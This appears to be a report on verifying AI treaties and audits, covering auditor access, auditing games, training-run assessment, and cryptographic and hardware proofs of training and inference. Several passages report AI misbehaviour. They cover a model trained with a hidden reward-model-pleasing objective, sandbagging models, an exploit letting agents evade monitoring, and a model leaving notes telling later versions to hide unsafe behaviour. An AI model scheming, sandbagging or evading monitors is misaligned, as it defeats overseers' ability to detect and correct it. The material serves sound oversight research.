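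Documents and data save auditors time and reveal problems outside the model. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work well, and an auditor with their code doesn't have to repeat that work. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors can also find flaws in the safeguards around a model. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, with access to internal code, documents and some staff. They found an exploit that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Auditors who could only question the model would probably not have found it.

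Auditors still need black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they are the minimum for an informative audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system being audited, which documents alone do not. They also work on any model, whatever its design. The paper's further claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice now looks too strong. Apollo Research (2026), which specialises in testing models for deception, warns that a model that detects that it is being tested may behave more safely during the test than after release. Apollo gives this as a reason for external evaluators to have deeper access, including white-box access.

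### Games in which auditors search for a planted flaw

One way to test whether better access helps is to plant a problem in a model and ask people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. A reward model is a program that scores a model's answers during post-training.

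The researchers trained the model to pursue the objective in stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 made-up flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws but not others. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

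Four teams then had three days to investigate the model for worrying behaviour and explain its cause, without being told how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. Marks and colleagues, who knew how the model had been trained, afterwards studied how each of eight auditing techniques worked on it.

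This result supports giving auditors more access, but the comparison is very small. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which of the two an auditor needs more.

The larger difficulty is that Anthropic trained the objective into the model on purpose. The training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, and an auditor who found those documents had most of the information needed to identify the objective. If an objective arose by accident, perhaps because many different training tasks each slightly rewarded the same bad habit, no such documents would exist. The auditors also had good reason to think something was wrong with the model, whereas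 a real auditor may have to decide when to stop searching a model that has nothing wrong with it.

Auditors did worse in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether a team could tell which of ten models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below their real ability. Sandbagging matters for any rule that depends on a capability threshold, since a model could stay under the threshold during the test and exceed it later. The team did not win. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so the paper does not count this as successful detection.

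Neither game yields a success rate that a treaty could rely on. According to the paper, detection rates in the sandbagging game were impossible to estimate because there was only one auditing team, which could not repeat a blind test after learning the answers. Automated auditors could in principle play the same game hundreds of times and produce reliable statistics, but the researchers judged in December 2025 that humans were still better at detection.

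The games suggest that access to a model's weights and data can help auditors find a flaw, at least when the flaw has left some trace there, but that such access guarantees very little. An inspector who found nothing with full access would have better evidence that the model has no flaw than one who found nothing with queries alone, but nobody can yet quantify how much better.

### What a test of the finished model misses

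Most outside testing before release examines the final checkpoint, or something close to it. This is too late to prevent harm during development, and it doesn't show what the model did inside the company before the test. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier.

The finished model may also look better than its training history would suggest. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, meaning covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding them from the developer. A scheming model would escape detection in a final test if it avoided visibly bad behaviour while anyone was watching and its reasoning was too obscure for testers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. Earlier checkpoints might be clumsier or easier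 to read, so an auditor who saw them might catch a tendency that later training had hidden.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Auditors might therefore want to read the training records as well as question the released model, although this finding does not show that the released model was scheming.

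Apollo describes three ways of examining a training run. The simplest is to test intermediate checkpoints. The evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or query the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd. Tests alone cannot establish whether a model schemed during the training tasks themselves, where it might have been repeatedly rewarded for it. That requires inspecting the training data, the tasks and the records of how the model behaved on them. These might also reveal whether a bad behavior came from one broken dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or from a weak pressure spread over hundreds of tasks.

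The third approach is to review the developer's decisions. Developers constantly notice bad behaviour during training and respond to it, for instance by returning to an earlier checkpoint or adding examples of better behaviour. Each response may be sensible, but a developer that keeps making changes until the warning signs disappear may be selecting for a model that doesn't show them, whether or not the cause of the bad behaviour is gone.

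Suppose a test catches a scheming model 80% of the time, and the developer responds to each failure by changing the model's behaviour on the test but not its goals. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An auditor who sees only the version that passed will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. The auditor also needs to know how many versions failed and what the developer did about them.

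Apollo intends to sell or otherwise provide such assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it openly acknowledges the weak points. It is "very uncertain" whether scheming would be easier to detect during training than afterwards. If scheming were equally well hidden throughout, examining earlier checkpoints would not help. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model arise naturally, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access.

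Auditors have other reasons to look at training besides scheming. The logs of a training run can show whether a developer tested a checkpoint before using it internally, which matters for the sort of rule that states might agree on. Evaluators can also work while the run is still going, so their assessments need not delay a release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has begun to let selected outside assessors see checkpoints, training data and source code.

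### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors deeper access. Model weights cost an enormous amount to produce, and they have leaked before. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The details of a training method can be just as valuable to a competitor and are much easier to take. Companies also have less admirable reasons for limiting access. Casper and colleagues note that an audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the company's reputation and perhaps make it legally liable.

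Weaker access also carries risks. Hurel and colleagues, with funding from Google, held workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists and mapped how an attacker could exploit seven types of access. Someone who can only query a model can still train an imitation of it on its answers, a practice known as distillation. The researchers rated permission to change the model's internals as the most dangerous type, because an attacker could insert a backdoor or remove the safety training. They present these ratings as expert judgements, not measured frequencies.

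To keep auditors from copying the weights, a developer can hold them on its own machines and let auditors work there or send code to run there. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that would let a remote auditor run almost any white-box test without being able to copy the weights. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one.

Designing such an interface is harder than it sounds, because information about activations can give away the weights. Many of a model's internal steps multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to get a new list y:

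y = Wx

An auditor who can read x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. If x has 10,000 entries, 10,000 suitably varied readings are enough in principle, and a model produces one reading for every token it processes. An auditor might therefore recover an entire table from a long document. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests, with some process for settling the dispute.

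A secure room at the developer's premises avoids part of this problem. The auditor can look at anything, but works on the company's computers and can take very little away. METR and Redwood worked roughly this way at OpenAI, where staff accompanied them and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the building. Casper and colleagues compare the arrangement to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person.

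Hurel and colleagues also recommend that developers hold the weights in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that lets approved software use data without letting anyone copy it out. They recommend logging each session, screening the people involved, and granting access in stages, so that evaluators get only what a particular test requires and their credentials expire automatically when it ends. Automatic expiry matters because an attacker could otherwise use a forgotten account long after an audit is over.

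Limits on outgoing data protect model weights very well because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If at most a gigabyte a day can leave the secure room, copying the model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The same limit protects large training datasets, but not an idea that fits into a few sentences, such as a new training method. Apollo points out that network controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering such an idea, and that the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement. It suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets have lost much of their value, or with the small slice of training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

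Casper and colleagues reply to the developers that employees already know these secrets and regularly move to competitors, so auditors under similar contracts need not add much risk. This is a fair answer for a local audit firm but less convincing for an international inspectorate. A company can sue an evaluator who breaks an agreement, but it may have no way to sue an inspector who goes home and briefs a foreign government. RUSI's framework deliberately excludes government regulators, and many of its controls are contractual. Inspections by rival states would have to rely more on technical controls, and the inspectors might still not get access to the most compact secrets.

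Keeping everything on the developer's machines also puts the inspectors' secrets at risk. A company that controls the room, the computers and the logs may be able to read every question an inspector asks, and an inspector who returned a year later with the same test would then learn very little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls for arrangements that protect the evaluator's test questions as well as the developer's model.

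## How can a developer prove what it trained and ran without handing over its secrets?

A developer and an inspector could both keep their secrets if the developer could prove a claim about its model without showing the inspector the model. Researchers have tried several approaches. A computer that both sides trust can repeat part of the work, a tamper-resistant chip can sign a record of what it ran, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that a particular computation gave a particular result. By the end of 2026, prototypes could prove which model had produced a short piece of text, even for a model with 400 billion weights. Nobody had done anything comparable for training a frontier model, a process that many proposed rules would cover.

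### Committing to a training record

A hash function converts a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A developer that publishes a file's hash has therefore committed to the file. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but the developer can't swap in a different file later. (An outsider who guessed the contents could confirm the guess by hashing it, so a careful developer mixes in some secret random characters first.)

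A training run involves too many files to publish a hash for each. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed a hash tree instead. The developer hashes each piece of the record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The developer signs the root and gives it to the verifier. If the record has 10,000 pieces, the developer can later prove that any one of them was in the record by revealing that piece and about 14 hashes.

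Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using such records to enforce rules on large training runs. His "training transcript" contains the settings of the run, the sequence of training data and a series of checkpoints. The settings and data almost completely determine the final weights, so a true transcript would let a verifier check many kinds of rule, such as a ban on certain data. Shavit adapted proof of learning, a technique other researchers had designed to settle disputes over who owned a model. It ​relies on the fact that a thief might have the final weights, but only the real trainer would have the intermediate checkpoints. Under a treaty, however, the verifier has to check the real trainer, which has months to forge a transcript.

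The check would go roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the data and code it uses between them.
2. It sends the verifier the root hash of the whole record.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random, a segment being the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The developer sends the checkpoints, data and code for those segments to a cluster of computers that both sides trust, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
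5. The cluster loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps, compares the result with the later checkpoint and reports only whether they agree.

The developer has to commit to the transcript before the segments are chosen at random, or it could prepare honest records for those segments alone. The verifier also has to check that the initial weights look random, since the developer could otherwise start from a model it had already trained in secret. It should also confirm that the final checkpoint matches the model the developer deploys, or the transcript might be a true account of some other, harmless run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could also save occasional signed snapshots of their memory, which would tie the transcript to the hardware. In 2025 they estimated that this was one to five years away.

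They say that partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, because the trusted data centre receives the entire transcript. The developer therefore still hands over its secrets, but to the data centre's computers rather than to the inspectors. Those computers must be built so that neither side can tamper with them or copy anything from them, and Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the infrastructure that states still need.

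### How much a random sample catches

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them. Each choice has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the developer falsifies 1% of the segments (f) and the verifier re-runs 300 segments (k), the chance of catching it is about 95%. In a run of 10,000 segments, that means repeating only 3% of the computation. If the developer falsifies only ten segments (0.1%), the same check catches it about 26% of the time, and if it falsifies one segment, the chance is 3%. To get back to 95% with ten false segments, the verifier would have to re-run about 2,600 segments. That is fewer than the formula gives, because the verifier never picks the same segment twice.

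This check therefore catches large falsifications easily but can miss small ones. Hiding 0.1% of compute barely affects a limit on total compute, but hiding a small share of the training data could undermine a ban on dangerous data. If the run processes 15 trillion tokens, each segment covers 1.5 billion, enough for 150,000 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each. A developer could hide a large collection of prohibited virology papers in one segment and have a 97% chance of escaping the check.

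*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks that take less computation than re-running the training. A verifier could run them on every segment and settle suspicious cases by re-running those segments. The verifier can look for odd jumps in the model's error or in how far the weights moved. It can also test whether a checkpoint shows signs of remembering the data that the developer says the model has just processed. This test would help to expose a developer that never used the declared data, but it is weaker evidence that the developer used nothing else.

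Re-running even a 3% sample of a frontier training run takes a lot of hardware. If the original run used 100,000 chips for 90 days, the trusted cluster would need 3,000 similar chips for 90 days. Saving a trillion-weight model 10,000 times at two terabytes each would also take 20 petabytes of storage, not counting the extra internal state that a re-run needs. Saving it only 1,000 times would reduce storage, but re-running 300 segments would then repeat 30% of the computation.

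### When honest computers disagree

Rounding makes the comparison in the last step harder, because the result of a sum can depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and sometimes on which part of the chip finishes first.

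According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so a verifier has no single correct result to compare against. The differences start out tiny, but they can accumulate because each training step builds on the one before.

One response is to accept near misses. Choi and colleagues count a segment as reproduced if, with high probability, the error is small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment:

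distance(re-run weights, reported weights) / distance(reported weights, starting weights) < ε

Here ε is the tolerance. The division matters because weights move very little in a short segment, so a fixed margin could pass a segment in which the developer had done something else entirely. *OVIG* (2026) instead compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates at each step, and sets its tolerance from the variation seen in honest runs.

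Whatever the tolerance ε, a developer that knows it can look for data that changes the model in a useful way while staying within the margin. Baker and colleagues list detecting such specially designed data and code as an open problem. Shorter segments make the problem easier because rounding errors have less time to grow, but they require more checkpoints.

In 2026 the method was still a proposal for frontier training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* judged that neither tolerance-based checking nor hardware attestation yet existed at that scale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. The paper estimated that this group would need 18 months to four years of research, then about four more years before the hardware was widespread.

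### Checking the logs of a model in use

Inference is easier to check than training because the weights stay fixed. A verifier can take one prompt and answer from the logs, run the prompt through a trusted copy of the model, and compare the two answers without repeating any earlier computation.

Language models usually choose each token at random from the probabilities they calculate, so even an honest provider's output would differ from a re-run. *DiFR* (2025) has the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines all the random choices, so that the checker can predict almost every token. In tests, the method distinguished a model almost perfectly from a cheaper version with weights rounded to four bits, using at most 300 tokens of output, and added no overhead for the provider.

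*TOPLOC* has the provider save a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, which a checker with the weights can recompute. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its authors' tests. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would store about eight terabytes daily. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far an answer departs from an idealised calculation with no rounding, on the theory that swapping the model causes larger departures than rounding does.

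These tests would probably catch a company that quietly served a cheaper model. A hostile state might exploit the remaining tolerance more cleverly, for example by hiding messages in the choice between equally acceptable outputs or by running undeclared work alongside the declared work (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). Statistical checks can limit how much gets through but can't reduce it to zero.

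Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that most of the apparent randomness in inference isn't random. With unmodified software, the same model gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the type of chip, software versions, number format, division of work among chips, and batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together) stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Of the conditions that must stay the same, only batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number for each pass through the model.

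Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. *Hawkeye* (2026) has the same aim. With such a program, a verifier could check work from a chip it doesn't own, and a mismatch of even one bit would mean that something in the declaration was wrong. The results are encouraging, but Cankaya tested the program mostly on separate parts of a four-billion-weight model, plus one complete pass, and not on training.

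Developers can also make their software repeatable from the start. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, recently added an option for this. One early version slowed inference by about 20%, according to Cankaya, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported almost no slowdown.

All these checks depend on a trusted place to keep the weights and a complete log. A developer that leaves 1,000 conversations out of the log will still pass every check on the conversations it includes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes recording traffic where it enters and leaves the data centre.

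### Sealed hardware that signs its own record

A trusted execution environment is a secure enclave of the kind Hurel and colleagues recommend for holding model weights. It encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. To produce an attestation, the chip hashes the software that starts in the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can check the signature.

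*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to let an auditor test a model when neither side trusts the other, without the auditor seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test questions. Each side first checks the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions and the program that marks the answers. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

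The signed result goes into a public log. When the developer offers the model to users, it loads the weights into another enclave, which runs them only if their hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the audited model. This should stop a developer from testing one model and deploying another.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

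| Benchmark | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects (correct answers) | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Summarising text (similarity to a reference summary) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, conversations that include attempts to provoke the model (toxic answers) | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves ran only on general-purpose processors (CPUs), not the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their detailed prices suggest that the second figure leaves out the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on a CPU with the same number of cores and no enclave, and $5.80 in the enclave,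 or about 48 times the GPU price. The researchers expect that a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times.

The protocol also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from it. This is convenient, but risky for any rule based on dangerous capabilities. Compression lowered this model's MMLU score by several points, and it might also make a dangerous model score below a threshold that the full version would exceed.

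*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that existing enclaves are generally not practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Anthropic has published research on running models in enclaves, but described it as an early sketch.

The more serious concern for a treaty is that the party suspected of cheating has the machine. Researchers have broken hardware attestation with physical attacks, and this party owns the building, has years to work on the chips, and might also have influence over the manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because an attacker only has to break one enclave.

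Ansari argues that inspectors should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, since no equipment can prevent it completely. This standard is sensible if breaking a seal has consequences, but a state that breaks one and copies the other side's test questions still keeps what it learned.

Attestation also depends on digital signatures, and news in late 2026 suggested that these may not stay secure. *AI #197*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reported that US agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to cryptography that quantum computers can't break. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House maintained that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Neither report mentions the keys inside AI chips. But anyone who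 broke a chip's signature scheme could forge its records, and replacing a key built into hardware is much harder than updating a website.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement would be that a model with a particular hash produces a particular answer to a particular prompt. The verifier doesn't need the weights, a trusted chip or a trusted cluster.

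Such proofs avoid the weakness of sampling by spreading every error over the whole record. Suppose two lists of a million numbers differ in one entry. Comparing 300 random entries would find the difference only 0.03% of the time. Now treat each list as the coefficients of a polynomial:

P(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + ...

Two different polynomials of this length agree at fewer than a million values of x. If the verifier picks x at random from 2¹²⁴ possibilities, the chance that they agree there is less than one in 10³¹. One random check on the encoded lists can therefore replace a million comparisons.

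To prove an inference, the developer first commits to the weights. It runs the model, then encodes and commits to the intermediate numbers in a similar way. It then has to show that the numbers satisfy the model's equations at random points it couldn't have predicted. Random masking hides the weights. Because the equations have to hold exactly, the leading systems replace the model's rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic.

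The time needed to produce a proof has fallen very quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

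*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Unlike FlashProve, Sable covers a complete reply, including the random choice of tokens and the decision to stop. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

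Proving an answer still takes far more computing than generating it. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long. But a developer could commit to all its answers and prove only the one in 1,000 that the verifier picked. If each proof took 80 times as much computing as the answer, this would add only 8% to the total. The sampling formula would apply again, so the verifier would catch a developer that often substituted another model but might miss one that did so only for a single important customer.

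The switch to whole numbers is a bigger obstacle than the cost. A FlashProve proof applies to the whole-number version of the model, but companies serve the ordinary version. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. This is unsurprising, because Solberg cites a disagreement rate of about 7% of tokens on one set of texts. At that rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 attempts if disagreements were independent. A company would have to serve the whole-number model to everyone or accept a looser check, which makes cheating easier.

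Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove replies from unmodified inference while hiding the weights. This would remove the obstacle, but the claim is recent and comes from one independent researcher, so others need to test it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that trades some certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the intermediate numbers, then reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to prove an inference by a seven-billion-weight model. But the chosen paths could easily miss a change to a few numbers, and the verifier sees the weights along those paths.

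Proofs of training are much further behind. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that governments rely on developers to report their own training compute because there is no technical way to verify it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers zero-knowledge proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion weights. Its largest case took 130.6 seconds to prove and covered a challenge of 512 tokens, while frontier models train on trillions.

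### Choosing a method

| Method | What it proves | Who sees the secrets | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running training segments | The declared data and code led to these weights, within a tolerance | The trusted cluster | About 3% of training compute in the example above, plus storage | Not demonstrated on a frontier run |
| Re-running logged answers | The declared model gave the logged answers | The trusted cluster | Very little for the developer; the checker repeats each sampled answer | Working software for open models |
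| Attested enclave | Particular software and weights ran on a particular chip | Nobody, if the chip is sound | About 48 times GPU inference in the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues, perhaps five times on newer chips | On sale, but unsuited to the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The committed model gives this answer | Nobody, though FlashProve reveals the model's architecture | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time for FlashProve | Research prototypes |

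An inspector who needed to know that a model had passed a biological-risk test before release could combine these methods. An enclave could run the secret test and sign a result that records the hash of the tested weights. Zero-knowledge proofs or log checks on a sample of later answers could then show that the same weights were in use. Rules about training data or compute will be harder to verify for some years because checking them, unlike checking a test result, requires something like re-running the training.

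Companies have their own reasons to develop some of these tools. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proving which model is running would help a developer detect an insider who had tampered with it, and customers may want to know they are getting the model they paid for. These commercial uses should improve the tools for checking inference, but there is less customer demand for proof of how a model was trained.

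Commercial tools may also be too weak for verification between rival states. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the technology behind 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference was already in commercial use, but rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings apply to current technology and rest partly on one person's reading of the evidence. Still, they suggest that states would want evidence from outside the data centre as well as proofs produced inside it.

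*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) is a survey by a self-described non-expert. It concludes from the state of the tools that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification would allow them to reopen.

### Proving that a test was a good one

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers into a certificate of its benchmark score. The certificate proves that the model got the score, but not that the benchmark is a good test.

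In the Attestable Audits prototype, a compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% if answers that the program couldn't read are left out. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU. Its published score is 66.7%, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the five worked examples in each prompt of the published test. An enclave would have signed any of these scores. If a treaty set its danger threshold at 60%, a developer could therefore choose an unhelpful prompt and stay below it with a validly signed score.

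The parties can prevent the crudest versions of this by agreeing on the test program in advance, since the attestation covers its hash. They could also let the program try many prompts, or fine-tune the model inside the enclave to bring out abilities it has learned to conceal. But a fixed program still can't notice something odd and follow it up, as the auditing teams in Anthropic's experiment did. The prototype's enclave releases only one overall score, because any further output might leak part of the model or the test. An auditor who wants to know why the model failed a particular question would have to negotiate to see its answer.

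## How could inspectors detect large AI computations that were not declared?

Proofs about declared work can't rule out a second model trained secretly. To rule that out, Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier account for all large-scale computing in the data centres it knows about and check that nobody has a large hidden collection of AI chips.

Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of methods for detecting undeclared computations. Three use hardware in or near the AI chips, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify a whole agreement by itself, so if one failed, the others would still work. Baker and colleagues thought a determined state could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers solved several open problems. The other three could start much sooner, but it is unclear how reliable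 they would be.

### Hardware in and around the chips

Features built into an AI chip offer the most direct view of what it does. Secure boot lets a chip start only with an approved version of its basic system software. That software could log every job and sign the log, so an operator couldn't run a job without recording it. Ordinary attestation, by contrast, covers only the jobs the owner chooses to show.

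A chip could also count its own operations. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but they were designed for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. A stronger proposal would spread small security circuits across the chip and have them deduct each computation from an allowance. Even 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. In April 2026 Ansari judged that this kind of metering still needed research, and cited an earlier review that noted there were no working prototypes.

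On-chip features share the main weakness of attestation, which is that the suspect owns the chips. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

A more drastic idea is to build chips that block forbidden computations. A hidden data centre that used them would be useless for violations unless its owner could bypass the block. But whoever issued permission to run computations could shut down another country's AI systems, and Ansari considers it speculative that states would accept such chips.

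Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that a verifier can get from suppliers it trusts and add to existing data centres. A tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, so a secret training run should produce traffic that the declared work doesn't explain.

Baker and colleagues estimate that the links between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second. A data centre with 10,000 chips, eight to a server, would need 1,250 taps. At full speed, these would receive a total of 125 terabytes a second, so they could keep only a random sample. Links between chips in the same server are faster and use proprietary hardware that is hard to modify.

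The sample is also hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of showing from network data that a cluster ran only the declared job. If the operator encrypts its traffic, the verifier's equipment needs the keys.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. They are simpler than taps and don't read the operator's data, but they give only indirect evidence of what the chips are computing. Ansari cites a study in which software used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, although nobody in the study was trying to disguise the training.

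Software that detects undeclared training runs with 95% accuracy could still produce mostly false alarms in a large data centre. Suppose that 100 of the centre's 10,000 jobs are undeclared training runs, and that the software correctly classifies 95% of these and 95% of the other jobs. It would flag 95 undeclared runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could use such alarms to decide where to look more closely, but not to accuse anyone.

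### Adding up the computation

Compute accounting can make better use of these measurements. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They run for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that goes into useful calculation:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The operator declares jobs that add up to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors re-run samples of them to confirm that they are genuine. That leaves about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, or 23% of the estimated total. Whether this is evidence of cheating depends on how accurate the estimate is:

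| Error in the estimate | Possible true total (FLOP) | Possible undeclared amount (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.14 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 7.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.35 × 10²⁵ | None to 5.5 × 10²⁴ |

With a 10% error, the declared total lies outside the possible range, and the operator would have to explain the discrepancy. With a 30% error, it lies within the range, so inspectors can't distinguish an honest operator from one that hid a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It isn't clear which error is more realistic. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would wrongly indicate that a site was training AI.

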